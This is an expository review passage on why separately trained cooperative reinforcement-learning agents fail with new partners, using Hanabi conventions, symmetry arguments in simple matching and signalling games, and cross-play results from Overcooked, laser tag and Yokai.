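People also use hints about one card to get another card played. The best-known technique is the finesse, which Bard and colleagues explain with the same four-player game, in which Ana holds a red 1 that would start the red stack. Suppose the teammate before Ana tells the player after her, here called Ben, that one of his cards is a 2. The card is a red 2, which cannot be played yet, but Ben may think it is the white 2 that the white stack needs.

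Ana can see that Ben's card is the red 2 and that he is about to play it too early. The hint makes sense only if she can prevent this mistake, so she concludes that she holds the red 1, probably as her newest card, and plays it. Ben can then play his red 2. One hint token has led to two plays, although nobody told Ana anything about her own hand.

In two-player games, Fukushima and Puphal looked for cases in which a colour hint pointed to one card and the partner immediately played a different card that no hint had ever pointed to. They found 193 in the human games. Going by the hints' literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did, a gap of 63.9 percentage points. Level 5 rarely made such plays, and its gap when it did was 6.1 points. None of the other four levels came close to the human pattern either.

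Fukushima and Puphal conjecture that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint, because its agents interpret each past move as the product of a fixed policy. People also have an advantage over the agents, because the hanab.live community writes the finesse down and teaches it. A second collection of 1,858 human games, which Dizdarević and colleagues had gathered from the same site, showed the same excess.

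#### The same person with different partners

Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 2,035 games in which 228 people played with hand-written AI partners. The original experiment randomly assigned one of three partners for each game. One partner, Outer, gave hints that added information, without considering how the person might interpret them. The other two, Intentional and Full, chose hints by predicting what the person would do in response. Full also treated the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

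| AI partner | Literal failure probability of the person's plays | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took about the same literal risk with each partner, but their cards failed about twice as often with Outer. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, so Fukushima and colleagues also calculated the gaps with every participant weighted equally, which gave 19.4, 19.7 and 4.9 points. Of the 69 people who played with both Full and Outer, 57 had a larger gap with Full. The gap therefore depends on which two players are paired.

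The contrast was sharpest for cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, 22.3% of these plays failed, far below the literal prediction of 68.5%. With AI partners, 84.3% failed, above the predicted 72.2%. People may have been acting on signals that their AI partners were not sending, much as level 5 did with level 1. The data cannot confirm this because nobody recorded why people chose those cards.

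There is better evidence that human pairs use the extra information. On each turn, Fukushima and colleagues compared the card a person played with the card in the same hand that looked safest on the literal information. The cards people played failed 5.3% of the time, even though they looked riskier, while the safest-looking cards would have failed 15.6% of the time.

### Blocking a convention

A convention can account for much of the gap without the team depending on it. To test for this dependence, Fukushima and Puphal blocked particular plays for a trained pair of level 5 agents, without letting them retrain. Whenever an agent's first choice was blocked, it had to take its next-best move.

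The researchers first stopped both agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint had pointed to it. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents kept using the convention. They made many of the blocked plays on their next turn, when the block no longer applied. Plays of cards hinted on earlier turns rose from 34% to 66% of all plays, and the gap on those plays nearly tripled. When the researchers instead banned every play of a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the total gap shrank to 3.5.

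They then sorted plays into about a hundred finer categories, using details such as the partner's last move, the hints a card had received and its position in the hand. Blocking the eight categories that contributed most to the gap, one at a time, lowered the score by a combined 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84 points. This fits the idea that when one way of sending a message is blocked, the agents use another, so the full loss appears only when several are blocked at once.

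Blocking a single category of plays lowered the score only slightly, and even that drop came largely from the disruption of blocking any plays at all. Blocking the largest category lowered the score by 0.39 points, while blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27. A convention's contribution to the gap is therefore a poor predictor of how much the team's score would drop without it.

These losses are also much smaller than those in many cross-play tests, probably because the agents don't misunderstand each other when a convention is blocked. They still agree on what the hint meant, so they can act on it a turn later.

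These results may not apply to ordinary self-play, because off-belief learning aims to produce agents that work with partners from other runs. Level 1 achieves this. Agents from five separate runs averaged 20.90 points together, almost the same as the 21.09 one of them scored with itself. At higher levels, the gaps were similar across runs for the most common kinds of play, and the largest differences were in categories that each made up less than 1% of plays. Neither of the two 2026 papers measures the gap in plain self-play agents such as ACHA, SAD or IPPO, whose scores collapsed with new partners. Measuring it could show whether these agents' hints carry more hidden meaning, or about the same amount in less compatible codes.

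### Arbitrary, hard to read, or different

Hu and colleagues call some of the SAD agents' conventions "inhuman" because people find them hard to understand. How hard a convention is to understand doesn't determine whether it is arbitrary or whether it differs from the one another run learned. Only a difference between runs can directly hurt cross-play.

An arbitrary convention does no harm if everyone shares it. On hanab.live, pairs who played together in only one sampled game, and whose players each appeared in at most two sampled games, still had a gap of 22.1 points. They probably cooperated so well because they had already learned the same conventions, not because no other conventions were possible.

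A convention can also be hard for people to understand and still work between partners that have never played together. Bard and colleagues consider HatBot's code not very intuitive for people, although people could learn to follow it. Any two copies of the program share the code from the start. The two ACHA agents' codes are both easy to explain, but they clash. Hu and colleagues found two meanings for a colour hint among agents trained with Other-Play, "play your fifth card" and "save this card", and these also clash.

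Arbitrariness is the hardest of these properties to establish, because it requires showing that another convention would have scored equally well. Level 5's rule that a colour hint marks a playable card may not be very arbitrary, because people use it too and it follows from the sensible assumption that a partner would not waste a token. The evidence for arbitrariness is stronger for the ACHA agents in Bard and colleagues' cross-play test, whose incompatible conventions all scored well in self-play.

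## Why do separate training runs choose different conventions?

Self-play rewards partners for agreeing, whichever option they agree on. Early in training no option has an advantage, so a small chance difference, such as in the random starting weights, tips both partners towards one of them. Training then strengthens that preference until it becomes a fixed convention. These chance differences vary between runs, so another run may settle on a different convention.

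### The smallest case

Two players each choose A or B. They earn 1 point if they match and nothing otherwise. Player 1 chooses A with probability p and player 2 with probability q, so their expected return is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The return J changes with p at the rate dJ/dp = 2q − 1 and with q at the rate dJ/dq = 2p − 1. Each player therefore gains by shifting towards whichever action the partner chooses more than half the time. At p = q = 1/2, both rates are zero and the pair earns 0.5 on average. Neither player can improve the return by changing alone, and a learning rule that followed these rates exactly would stay there.

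But this balance is unstable. A network usually stores its preferences as unbounded numbers and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. With two options, one number per player is enough. Player 1 has p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so x = 0 gives p = 1/2 and a larger x makes A more likely. Player 2 has the same formula with y. Gradient ascent, the basic training rule, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the return:

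dx/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dy/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

Near the balance point, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and 2q − 1 is about y/2, so dx/dt ≈ y/8. In the same way, dy/dt ≈ x/8. Adding and subtracting these gives

d(x + y)/dt ≈ (x + y)/8

d(x − y)/dt ≈ −(x − y)/8.

The sum x + y, which measures how far the players lean the same way, grows exponentially, while the difference x − y, which measures how far they lean apart, shrinks. Both players end up always choosing A if p + q starts above 1, and always choosing B if it starts below 1.

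Suppose player 1 initially chooses A with probability p = 0.52 and player 2 with probability q = 0.49. Player 2 leans slightly towards B, but player 1 leans more strongly towards A. Player 2 therefore moves towards A about twice as fast as player 1 moves towards B, and soon both favour A. If player 1 had started two percentage points lower, at 0.50, both would have ended on B.

When one network controls both players, as in many Hanabi experiments, p and q are always equal, so the partners cannot favor different conventions. Any starting value other than exactly one half then leads directly to a convention.

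Even a perfectly balanced start would not last in practice, because training estimates the rates from a sample of games. If the first rewarded game is a match on B, the update makes B more likely for both players. Forkel and colleagues name random starting weights, noisy estimates and errors in the critic as sources of such accidents. Methods like IPPO train the critic to predict the points still to come, which helps them judge each action. If the critic overrates one of two equivalent actions, the policy will drift towards it. In Forkel and colleagues' two-player Hanabi tests, agents whose training relied heavily on the critic tended to show a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

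Once a convention has formed, training rarely undoes it. If both players choose A 99% of the time, a player who switches to B matches in only 1% of games. They would have to switch together, but each update depends only on what a small change would gain given the partner's current behaviour. In full Hanabi, Bard and colleagues found that independent ACHA runs ended in a wide range of local optima (policies that no small change improves), and that most were hard to escape.

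### Many choices at once

Training a Hanabi policy settles many such questions. Suppose there are k of them, each with two possible answers, and that in each run every answer is set by an independent fair coin toss. Two runs then agree on all of them with probability 2^(−k), which is 1/32 for five questions and 1/1024 for ten. Even if partners could tolerate up to two disagreements out of ten, only about 5.5% of pairs would be compatible.

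In Hanabi, a code could use each of the five colours to tell a partner to play a different card from their hand of five. Relabelling the colours gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 versions of this code. If every run picked a version at random, two runs would pick the same one only once in 120 times, and on average they would agree on the meaning of just one colour.

Other codes have fewer versions. The ACHA agent that reacted to all five colours in nearly the same way used a code with practically only one version. A code that gives one colour a special meaning and treats the other four alike has five.

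These figures show how fast the room for disagreement grows, but they do not predict cross-play scores, because real conventions are neither independent nor equally likely. Once a red hint means "play your first card", a blue hint is more useful if it means something else. The rules or the learning method may also favour some conventions over others. If there are two options and each run settles on A with probability r, two runs agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². That is 0.5 when r is 0.5, but 0.82 when r is 0.9. With ten independent choices, two runs would agree on all of them 0.1% of the time when r is 0.5 and 14% of the time when r is 0.9. Strong biases could explain why most Rainbow runs learned nearly the same strategy.

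### Better options that self-play passes over

Sometimes a task has a choice that strangers could agree on, but self-play training doesn't favor it. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers are identical, they can only guess, and they average 0.1 points.

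If one of the ten levers pays 0.9 instead of 1, the best joint policy in self-play uses one of the other nine and earns 1. Two runs that each settle on one of those nine at random match one time in nine, so their agents average 0.11 when paired. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that the payoffs alone distinguish from the rest, so they earn 0.9 when paired across runs.

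Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game using exact gradients rather than estimates from sampled games. The self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Since there was no sampling noise, the differences between runs presumably came from their starting policies.

One designer cannot solve the problem alone. Treutlein and colleagues consider an agent trained to do as well as possible with a population of self-play agents. It would choose at random among the nine better levers and average only 0.11. The odd lever would earn it nothing, because none of its partners use that lever. Choosing the odd lever helps only if the partner's designer has reasoned the same way.

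In a game that Forkel and colleagues use, by contrast, a cautious player does well even with ordinary self-play agents. Both players receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Player chooses 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player chooses 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, the best pairs earn 2 points by always choosing action 1 together or always choosing action 2 together. The rules give no reason to prefer one action to the other, so separate runs can settle on different ones. When agents from different runs play together, about half the pairings match and earn 2 points, while the rest mismatch and earn −2, for an average of 0. Action 3 earns 1 point with any partner, which is more than this average but less than the best pairs earn in self-play.

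Self-play moves away from this safe action as soon as the partner becomes predictable enough. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the partner chooses 1, 2 and 3. Action 1 earns 2a − 2b + c on average, which is more than the safe action's payoff of 1 whenever a is more than three times b. The partner can easily become that predictable within a single run, but action 3 remains the better choice across runs, where 1 and 2 are equally common.

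### Opposite codes for the same message

Hanabi hints also carry information, unlike the levers. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a small game that adds this feature. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing any reward. She can also give up some reward to show Bob the pet, or end the game for a small guaranteed reward. Bob can guess or take a small guaranteed reward instead.

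In the version that Forkel and colleagues use, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Showing the pet loses 3, and ending the game earns 1. Two codes reach the maximum of 10: "on" for cat and "off" for dog, or the reverse. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, Bob guesses wrong every time and they score −10. Showing the pet lets Bob guess correctly without a code, for a score of 10 − 3 = 7, so it would work between strangers.

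The matching game from the beginning is hidden inside this one. Let p be the probability that Alice uses the first code and q the probability that Bob reads her signal by it. If Alice always signals and Bob always guesses, their expected return is

J = 20[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − 10.

This is the earlier formula, scaled and shifted. It has the same unstable balance at p = q = 1/2, where signals carry no information and the pair averages 0. As before, a slight lead for either code grows until the pair uses only that code.

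Hu and colleagues ran self-play ten times on the original version, in which showing the pet takes 5 points off the score. In cross-play, about half the pairings scored +10 and the rest scored −10. All the agents had learned to signal, but they had split between the two codes.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, found a similar split in a tiny three-player game related to Hanabi. The dealer draws one of two equally likely hands. Player 1 sees the hand and sends one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 must then both choose the action that fits the hand. Everyone earns 1 point if they do and 0 otherwise.

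MacQueen and Wright trained 30 self-play runs from different random starts. They used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method known from poker that shifts each player towards the choices it would have done better to make. Some runs learned one meaning for the signals and some learned the other, so the split does not depend on softmax gradient ascent, which works differently. In the worst mixture of runs, a player lost about 1 point, the entire reward, compared with self-play. If both meanings were equally common, three players from different runs would all use the same one only one time in four.

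Differences between runs can be harmless. MacQueen and Wright also trained agents on three-player Leduc poker, a game with a very small deck. The runs learned noticeably different strategies, but their bounds imply that no player lost more than about 0.06 chips by facing strategies from other runs. Poker players compete, so they have little need to match each other's choices.

### What a symmetry is

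In the matching and signalling games, a relabelling turns one convention into the other: swap A with B, or cat with dog. Forkel and colleagues define such a symmetry, written φ, as a one-to-one relabelling of the states, of each player's actions and of each player's observations. It must leave the task unchanged, which means that for all states s and s′ and all joint actions a:

- T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a), where T is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
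- R(φ(s′), φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s′, s, a), where R is the reward for that step.
- U(φ(s)) = φ(U(s)), where U(s) is what the players observe in state s.

The relabelled starting states must also be as likely as the originals, and legal actions must stay legal. In Hanabi, swapping red and blue everywhere meets these conditions because both colours have the same cards and score the same way. Swapping the 1s and 2s does not meet them, because every stack has to start with a 1 and the deck contains more 1s than 2s.

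A symmetry also relabels policies. If τ is everything a player has seen and done so far, the relabelled policy is

φ(π)(a | τ) = π(φ⁻¹(a) | φ⁻¹(τ)).

The player translates its situation back into the old labels, looks up what the old policy would do, and translates that action into the new labels. If the old policy plays its newest card after a red hint, the relabelled policy plays its newest card after a blue hint.

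The relabelled pair scores exactly as well as the original. The probability of any complete game is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, of each action and of each resulting state. Relabel the whole game and let both players follow their relabelled policies, and every factor stays the same. So do the rewards. Summing over all possible games gives

J(φ(π1), φ(π2)) = J(π1, π2).

If a pair of policies is optimal, its relabelled version must therefore be optimal too. But the equation holds only when both players switch to the new labels. It does not cover J(π1, φ(π2)), where player 1 keeps the old policy and player 2 uses the relabelled one. Separate training runs can produce this mixed pair, which scores −10 instead of 10 in the signalling game.

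The training rule has the same symmetry. Forkel and colleagues prove this for policies stored as a table, with separate numbers for each situation, when training follows the exact gradient. Relabelling the starting policy relabels every later step in the same way, including the final convention. So if each starting policy is as likely as its relabelled versions, a run is equally likely to end with any relabelled version of a convention. The proof does not apply exactly to neural networks, but designers usually draw a network's starting weights without regard to which input stands for red and which for blue.

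Two training runs of the same program with different random seeds share labels. For example, colour 1 may be red in both, and the runs would agree if both broke ties in favour of the lowest number. But ordinary self-play doesn't reward that tie-breaking rule more than any other, so the runs don't use the shared numbering to choose a convention.

### Players without a common language

Economists studied a similar problem before deep reinforcement learning. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed repeated coordination games in which players have identical preferences but do not know which of several equilibria their partners will choose. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, describe the central assumption as the lack of a common language. The players have no shared names for their actions, so they cannot both follow an instruction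 such as "choose A".

A player must therefore treat all indistinguishable actions the same way, and players in the same position must follow the same strategy. Haller and Crawford call strategies that meet both conditions "attainable" and assume that players use the best of them.

Suppose two such players repeat the matching game and see the result of each round. In the first round, nothing distinguishes the actions, so both players have to choose at random, and they match half the time. After a match, one action stands out as the one they both chose, and they can match in every later round by repeating it.

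After a miss, both players are still in the same position, even though each can tell its own action from its partner's. If both stay or both switch, they miss again, so they have to keep choosing at random. On average, it takes them two rounds to find their first match.

With three actions, if the players choose differently in the first round, exactly one action is left that neither chose. Both can recognise it, so they can both choose it in the second round. This guarantees a match by round two, which is impossible with only two actions. In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, players sometimes start with an inferior action in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

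Goyal and Janssen object that one match does not settle what the players should do next. Two players who have just both chosen A could both stay with A, or they could both alternate between A and B. Either plan would keep them matched forever, but if one player stays while the other alternates, they fail to match in the next round. Playing more rounds does not solve this, because any finite record fits many different plans. Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational players already need some convention, such as "repeat what worked", before they can learn another.

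People would probably choose repeating because it seems the simplest plan, but this reasoning assumes that both players judge simplicity alike and expect each other to act on it.

In self-play, the learning rule supplies this missing convention by making rewarded actions more likely. An early accidental match therefore becomes a precedent, which later training reinforces, but only within that run. When agents from two runs meet, they have no shared history, as in the first round. Instead of choosing at random, each plays the convention it learned with its old partner. They cannot build a new precedent because cross-play allows no further learning.

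People usually have more clues about which convention others will choose. Hu and colleagues and Treutlein and colleagues both mention Thomas Schelling's question of where two friends should meet if they have lost each other in New York. Some places stand out because of what people already know about the city, even though the payoffs alone would not favor any of them.

### Equally good conventions that no relabelling connects

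Symmetry explains clashes between conventions that are relabelled copies of each other. But as Hu and colleagues point out in *Off-Belief Learning*, not every arbitrary convention breaks a symmetry. A small change to the matching game shows how this can happen. Both players again receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
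| Player chooses B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player chooses C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Two players earn 1 point if they both choose A or both choose B, and nothing if one chooses A and the other chooses B. A player who chooses A also earns something with a partner who chooses C, but a player who chooses B does not, so no relabelling turns A into B. The game's only symmetry is the one that leaves every label as it is, but it still has two incompatible optimal conventions, always choosing A and always choosing B.

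Such conventions need not be equally likely. If both players start by choosing at random, A earns 0.5 on average and B only 0.33, so training favours A. Most runs that start near this point would learn A and do well in cross-play. Cross-play can fail if another designer's method, or an unusual start, leads one run to learn B.

In Hanabi, one team can learn to signal which cards to play mainly through rank hints, and another mainly through colour hints. Swapping colours turns one colour code into another but never into a rank code. Treutlein and colleagues prove that, in some tasks, training that accounts for every symmetry still leaves optimal policies that are incompatible with each other.

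Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents consistently learned to use rank hints. They had to add a reward for hinting colours early in training to get an agent that used colour hints. The rank-based agents averaged 21.77 points with each other but 4.05 with the colour-based agent. The colour-based agent averaged 21.78 points with agents trained by level 4 off-belief learning, so weak play on its part does not explain the difference.

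## In which other tasks does the same collapse occur?

Separately trained agents also do badly together in cooking games, a card game about sorting colours and a simple form of laser tag. In other tasks they do almost as well together as with their training partners, and a short proof shows that the failure can't occur in games like chess.

### Why chess is different

In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two training runs each reach an equilibrium, (π1, π2) in one run and (ρ1, ρ2) in the other. Let u be the first player's average payoff, so the second player's is −u.

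Now let π1 play against ρ2. Because (π1, π2) is an equilibrium, the second player cannot lower u by switching from π2 to ρ2. Because (ρ1, ρ2) is an equilibrium, the first player cannot raise u by switching from ρ1 to π1. Therefore

u(π1, π2) ≤ u(π1, ρ2) ≤ u(ρ1, ρ2).

The same reasoning for ρ1 against π2 gives

u(ρ1, ρ2) ≤ u(ρ1, π2) ≤ u(π1, π2).

Both lines can be true only if all four payoffs are equal, so neither player loses anything by meeting an opponent from another run.

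With a shared reward J, both players want to raise the payoff, which reverses one of the inequalities. The two equilibria now imply J(π1, ρ2) ≤ J(π1, π2) and J(π1, ρ2) ≤ J(ρ1, ρ2). These inequalities limit how high the mixed pair's score can be, but not how low.

The proof also fails for three or more players, even if they compete. MacQueen and Wright mention a self-play program for the board game Diplomacy that does well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like agents. They looked for games with several players in which self-play is still safe, starting from constant-sum polymatrix games. In these, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others, uses one strategy in all these games, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The two players' payoffs in each game always add up to the same total, as in chess.

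In one three-player game, a strategy that is safe against a player's training opponents can fail against new ones. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. Suppose that in training, player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, and their attacks cancel out. If one of them alone switched to attacking player 0, it would win an amount β there but lose β to the other attacker, so neither has a reason to switch. But if player 0 later meets two opponents who both attack it, it loses 2β by relaxing.

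MacQueen and Wright prove a limit on such losses that depends on two quantities. One, γ, is the most that any player could gain in one of its two-player games by changing its strategy in that game alone. The other, δ, is the largest error in any player's payoff when a polymatrix game of this kind stands in for the real game. With n players, the loss from meeting new opponents is at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

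In the example, δ is 0 and γ is β, so the limit is 2β, which is exactly how much player 0 loses. The result applies to learning methods that, in the long run, do at least as well on average as the best single strategy would have done.

γ averaged 0.004 and δ averaged 0.009 in three-player Leduc poker, where separate runs lost little. Both were much higher in the tiny signalling game related to Hanabi.

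The limit is uninformative for two players with a shared reward. In the matching game, the best constant-sum approximation gives each player half a point whatever happens, so δ is 1/2, γ is 0, and the limit is 1 point, the whole reward. In any other two-player task with a shared reward, 2δ is also at least the difference between the best and worst outcomes. The theorem can show that some competitive games are safe, but we need experiments to find out which cooperative tasks collapse.

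### Laser tag, apples and meeting points

Two years before the first Hanabi matrices, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents lose when their partner comes from another run. Their agents moved around a grid, seeing up to 17 squares ahead but only two behind. Lanctot and colleagues recorded the scores in what they called a joint-policy correlation matrix, which is another name for a cross-play matrix, and calculated the share of the score that agents lost:

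loss = (mean diagonal score − mean off-diagonal score) / mean diagonal score.

In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, which sends the other back to a starting position. When agents from different runs played together, their combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map, by more than 60% on a larger one and by 72% on the largest, from 20.15 to 5.71. It fell by only 0.3% in a game about gathering apples, and by 2.2% in a pathfinding game that rewards both agents once both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that the last two games need no coordination.

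In laser tag, each agent scores by hitting the other, so a failure of cooperation is unexpected. The game is not zero-sum, though, because an agent that gets hit loses no points. A lower combined score means that the agents landed fewer hits, but not that they attached different meanings to anything. Each may just have learned where its usual opponent tends to go. Such habits would matter more on a large map, where an agent sees a smaller share of the map, and the drop in score did grow with map size.

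Lanctot and colleagues call the problem overfitting to the other agent. When they trained agents against a mixture of earlier policies instead of a single opponent, the loss on the largest map fell from 72% to 15%.

### Unfamiliar kitchens

The cause of low cross-play scores is also uncertain in Overcooked, a research version of a popular video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They carry onions to a pot, put the cooked soup on a plate and deliver it, and each delivery earns both of them the same reward. Both can see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything.

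Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked in *OvercookedV2* whether agents fail with new partners in Overcooked because their conventions clash or because the new partners lead them into situations they have never seen. For example, an agent that can make soup may still get stuck if its partner leaves a plate in an unusual place.

The original game makes this likely because the cooks always start in the same positions and nothing in the kitchen happens at random. A team can therefore reach the best possible score by following a fixed list of moves without looking at the kitchen, so agents that practise only with themselves may see a narrow range of situations. When people playing an online version put plates on several counters, the trained agents stood still in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

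Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game to show that unfamiliar situations alone can ruin cross-play. It is a version of the cat-and-dog signalling game in which Alice presses one of several buttons. Each button is connected to two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the pet determines which one lights up. Bob can therefore work out the pet from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice chose.

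Ten pairs of agents learned the game in self-play and did well with their own partners but failed with others. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had learned what to do only for the bulbs those buttons lit. A Bob that trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. No two pairs disagreed about what an odd or even bulb meant, because the game fixed the meaning.

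In Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues tested the idea with a method they call state augmentation. They trained ten agents, let every pair play together, and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then continued training with a copy of itself, but started each game from a randomly chosen saved situation. They repeated this ten times during training and kept the total practice the same as in ordinary self-play. Agents from different runs never trained together.

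| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, augmented | Cross-play, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

There was no collapse in the first two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, the wider range of starting situations removed nearly all of the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failure in Overcooked comes from poor state coverage, meaning that training included too few of the situations that new partners create.

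That conclusion is a little too strong for the other two kitchens. In Coordination Ring the gap shrank from 118 points to 71, and in Counter Circuit from 104 to 44. Some of the remaining gap could come from a real clash between strategies, since Gessler and colleagues think Coordination Ring has two equally good ones. Self-play scores also rose in both kitchens, so part of the cross-play improvement came from better cooking in general.

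The saved situations may also have carried some information between runs. They came from games among all ten agents, and the state of a kitchen reflects its cooks' habits, such as where they leave plates. An agent that starts from these kitchens might pick up some of the others' habits without ever playing with them.

### Hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues then built Overcooked V2, in which cooks do have to communicate. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and there are several ingredients. The game picks a recipe at random and shows it on a display that may be visible to only one cook. Delivering the wrong dish costs points.

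The kitchens come in three kinds, each with two versions. In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other, for a small penalty. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the game signals when a delivery was correct, so partners could work out a code as they play. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the signal, but the cook who knows the recipe can put an ingredient in the pot for the other to see.

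The table gives average scores for ten runs of each method. The self-play score of 195 comes from a later table by Chirra and colleagues, and the others come from Gessler and colleagues.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, augmented | Cross-play, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
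| Test-Time, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 192 | 60 |

Ordinary self-play agents had learned private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, some pairs stopped working altogether and others kept delivering the wrong dish. Average scores were negative, so wrong deliveries were common, since a pair that did nothing would have scored zero.

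State augmentation helped much less here than in the original game. It made no real difference in the ring version of Grounded Coordination, and in three other kitchens cross-play scores stayed below zero. A cook can't learn what a tomato on the middle counter is supposed to mean by practising in more kitchens if separate runs have given it different meanings.

The simple Demo Cook kitchen is an exception. Augmentation raised its cross-play score from 36 to 112, closing more than half of the gap. An ingredient in the pot is part of the dish as well as a signal, so its meaning is less arbitrary than that of an ingredient on a counter. Unfamiliar situations may therefore cause more of the failure in this kitchen.

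The V2 results are still weaker evidence for clashing conventions than they look. When one cook knows something the other doesn't, the right move depends on what has happened so far as well as the current state of the kitchen. A saved situation restores where everything is but not what happened before. Agents may therefore still have been unprepared for a stranger's sequence of moves, even after practising from many of the kitchens those moves produce.

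### Sorting cards that nobody can see

Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players group face-down cards by colour. On each turn a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on the table. A hint card shows one or more colours and is meant to describe the card beneath it, but the rules allow inaccurate hints. Once a card has a hint on it, nobody can look at or move that card again.

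Instead of taking a turn, a player may declare the game over. The team wins if every colour is in one connected group, and it scores much higher for ending early because unused hints are worth the most points. If a colour is still split up, the team scores zero or slightly below zero. A good player therefore has to work out from a partner's moves where the unseen cards are.

In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) trained 12 IPPO agents on a version of the game with nine cards in three colours. They let agents keep seeing the colour of any card they had already looked at, so that forgetting would not affect the results. With two players, the agents averaged 7.5 points in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play. With three, they averaged 7.8 and 0.2. Four-player teams never learned the game properly and scored 0.5 even in self-play.

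In two-player self-play, agents ended 89% of games early and were right to do so 92% of the time. With partners from other runs, they were more cautious and ended 35% of games early, but were right to do so only half the time.

One convention that could cause this is always gathering cards of a given colour in the same part of the table. A partner who knows the habit can tell a card's colour from where it ends up, but a partner with a different habit infers the wrong colour. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the cards' colours from the agents' internal memory. The classifiers did worse when the agents were playing with strangers, so the agents' memory held less usable information about the cards.

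Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that the game's general difficulty can't explain the gap, because agents that found it too hard to learn would also do badly in self-play. This argument is convincing for two and three players, but it doesn't rule out poor state coverage, which also leaves self-play scores high. Agents would lose track of the colours whether they misread a stranger's moves or had never seen such moves before.

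Chirra and colleagues report that policies a language model wrote as code averaged 7.3 points across separate runs in the same two-player version of Yokai, so the game's rules do not make the collapse unavoidable.

### Telling a clash from unfamiliarity

One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether a single fixed policy could do well with all of the strangers. Such a policy exists in the Button Game, because Bob only has to check whether the bulb's number is odd or even. In the cat-and-dog game, separate training runs can produce opposite codes, so if Bob has only the light to go on, he cannot be right with every partner, however many situations he has practised.

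Researchers can test this by training a new agent to play with all the separately trained agents. If the new agent cannot tell its partners apart and still does well with all of them, their conventions did not conflict. If it can remember earlier moves, the result is harder to interpret, because it may have learned to recognise each partner's conventions during the game.

The pattern of scores in a cross-play matrix can also help distinguish incompatible conventions from fragile agents. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) treats a convention as a set of policies that score well with one another. It compares agents' rows of cross-play scores and groups agents that do well and badly with the same partners. If runs have split between a few conventions, the matrix should contain blocks of high scores surrounded by low ones, whereas an agent that is merely fragile should do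 badly with almost everyone.

Blocks can also appear when no meanings conflict. In the Button Game, pairs that happened to settle on the same buttons would do well together and fail with the rest. Since Sriraman and colleagues define compatibility by score alone, their method would count these pairs as sharing a convention. The method also requires the researcher to choose the number of groups.

The kind of mistake can also help identify the cause. An agent that freezes or repeats a useless movement is probably in a situation it never practised. One that delivers the wrong dish without hesitating has more likely misread a signal. Neither sign is conclusive, and many agents probably have both problems at once. A clash of conventions leads to unusual situations, and an agent that handles those badly makes the failure worse.

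### Cars that get along with strangers

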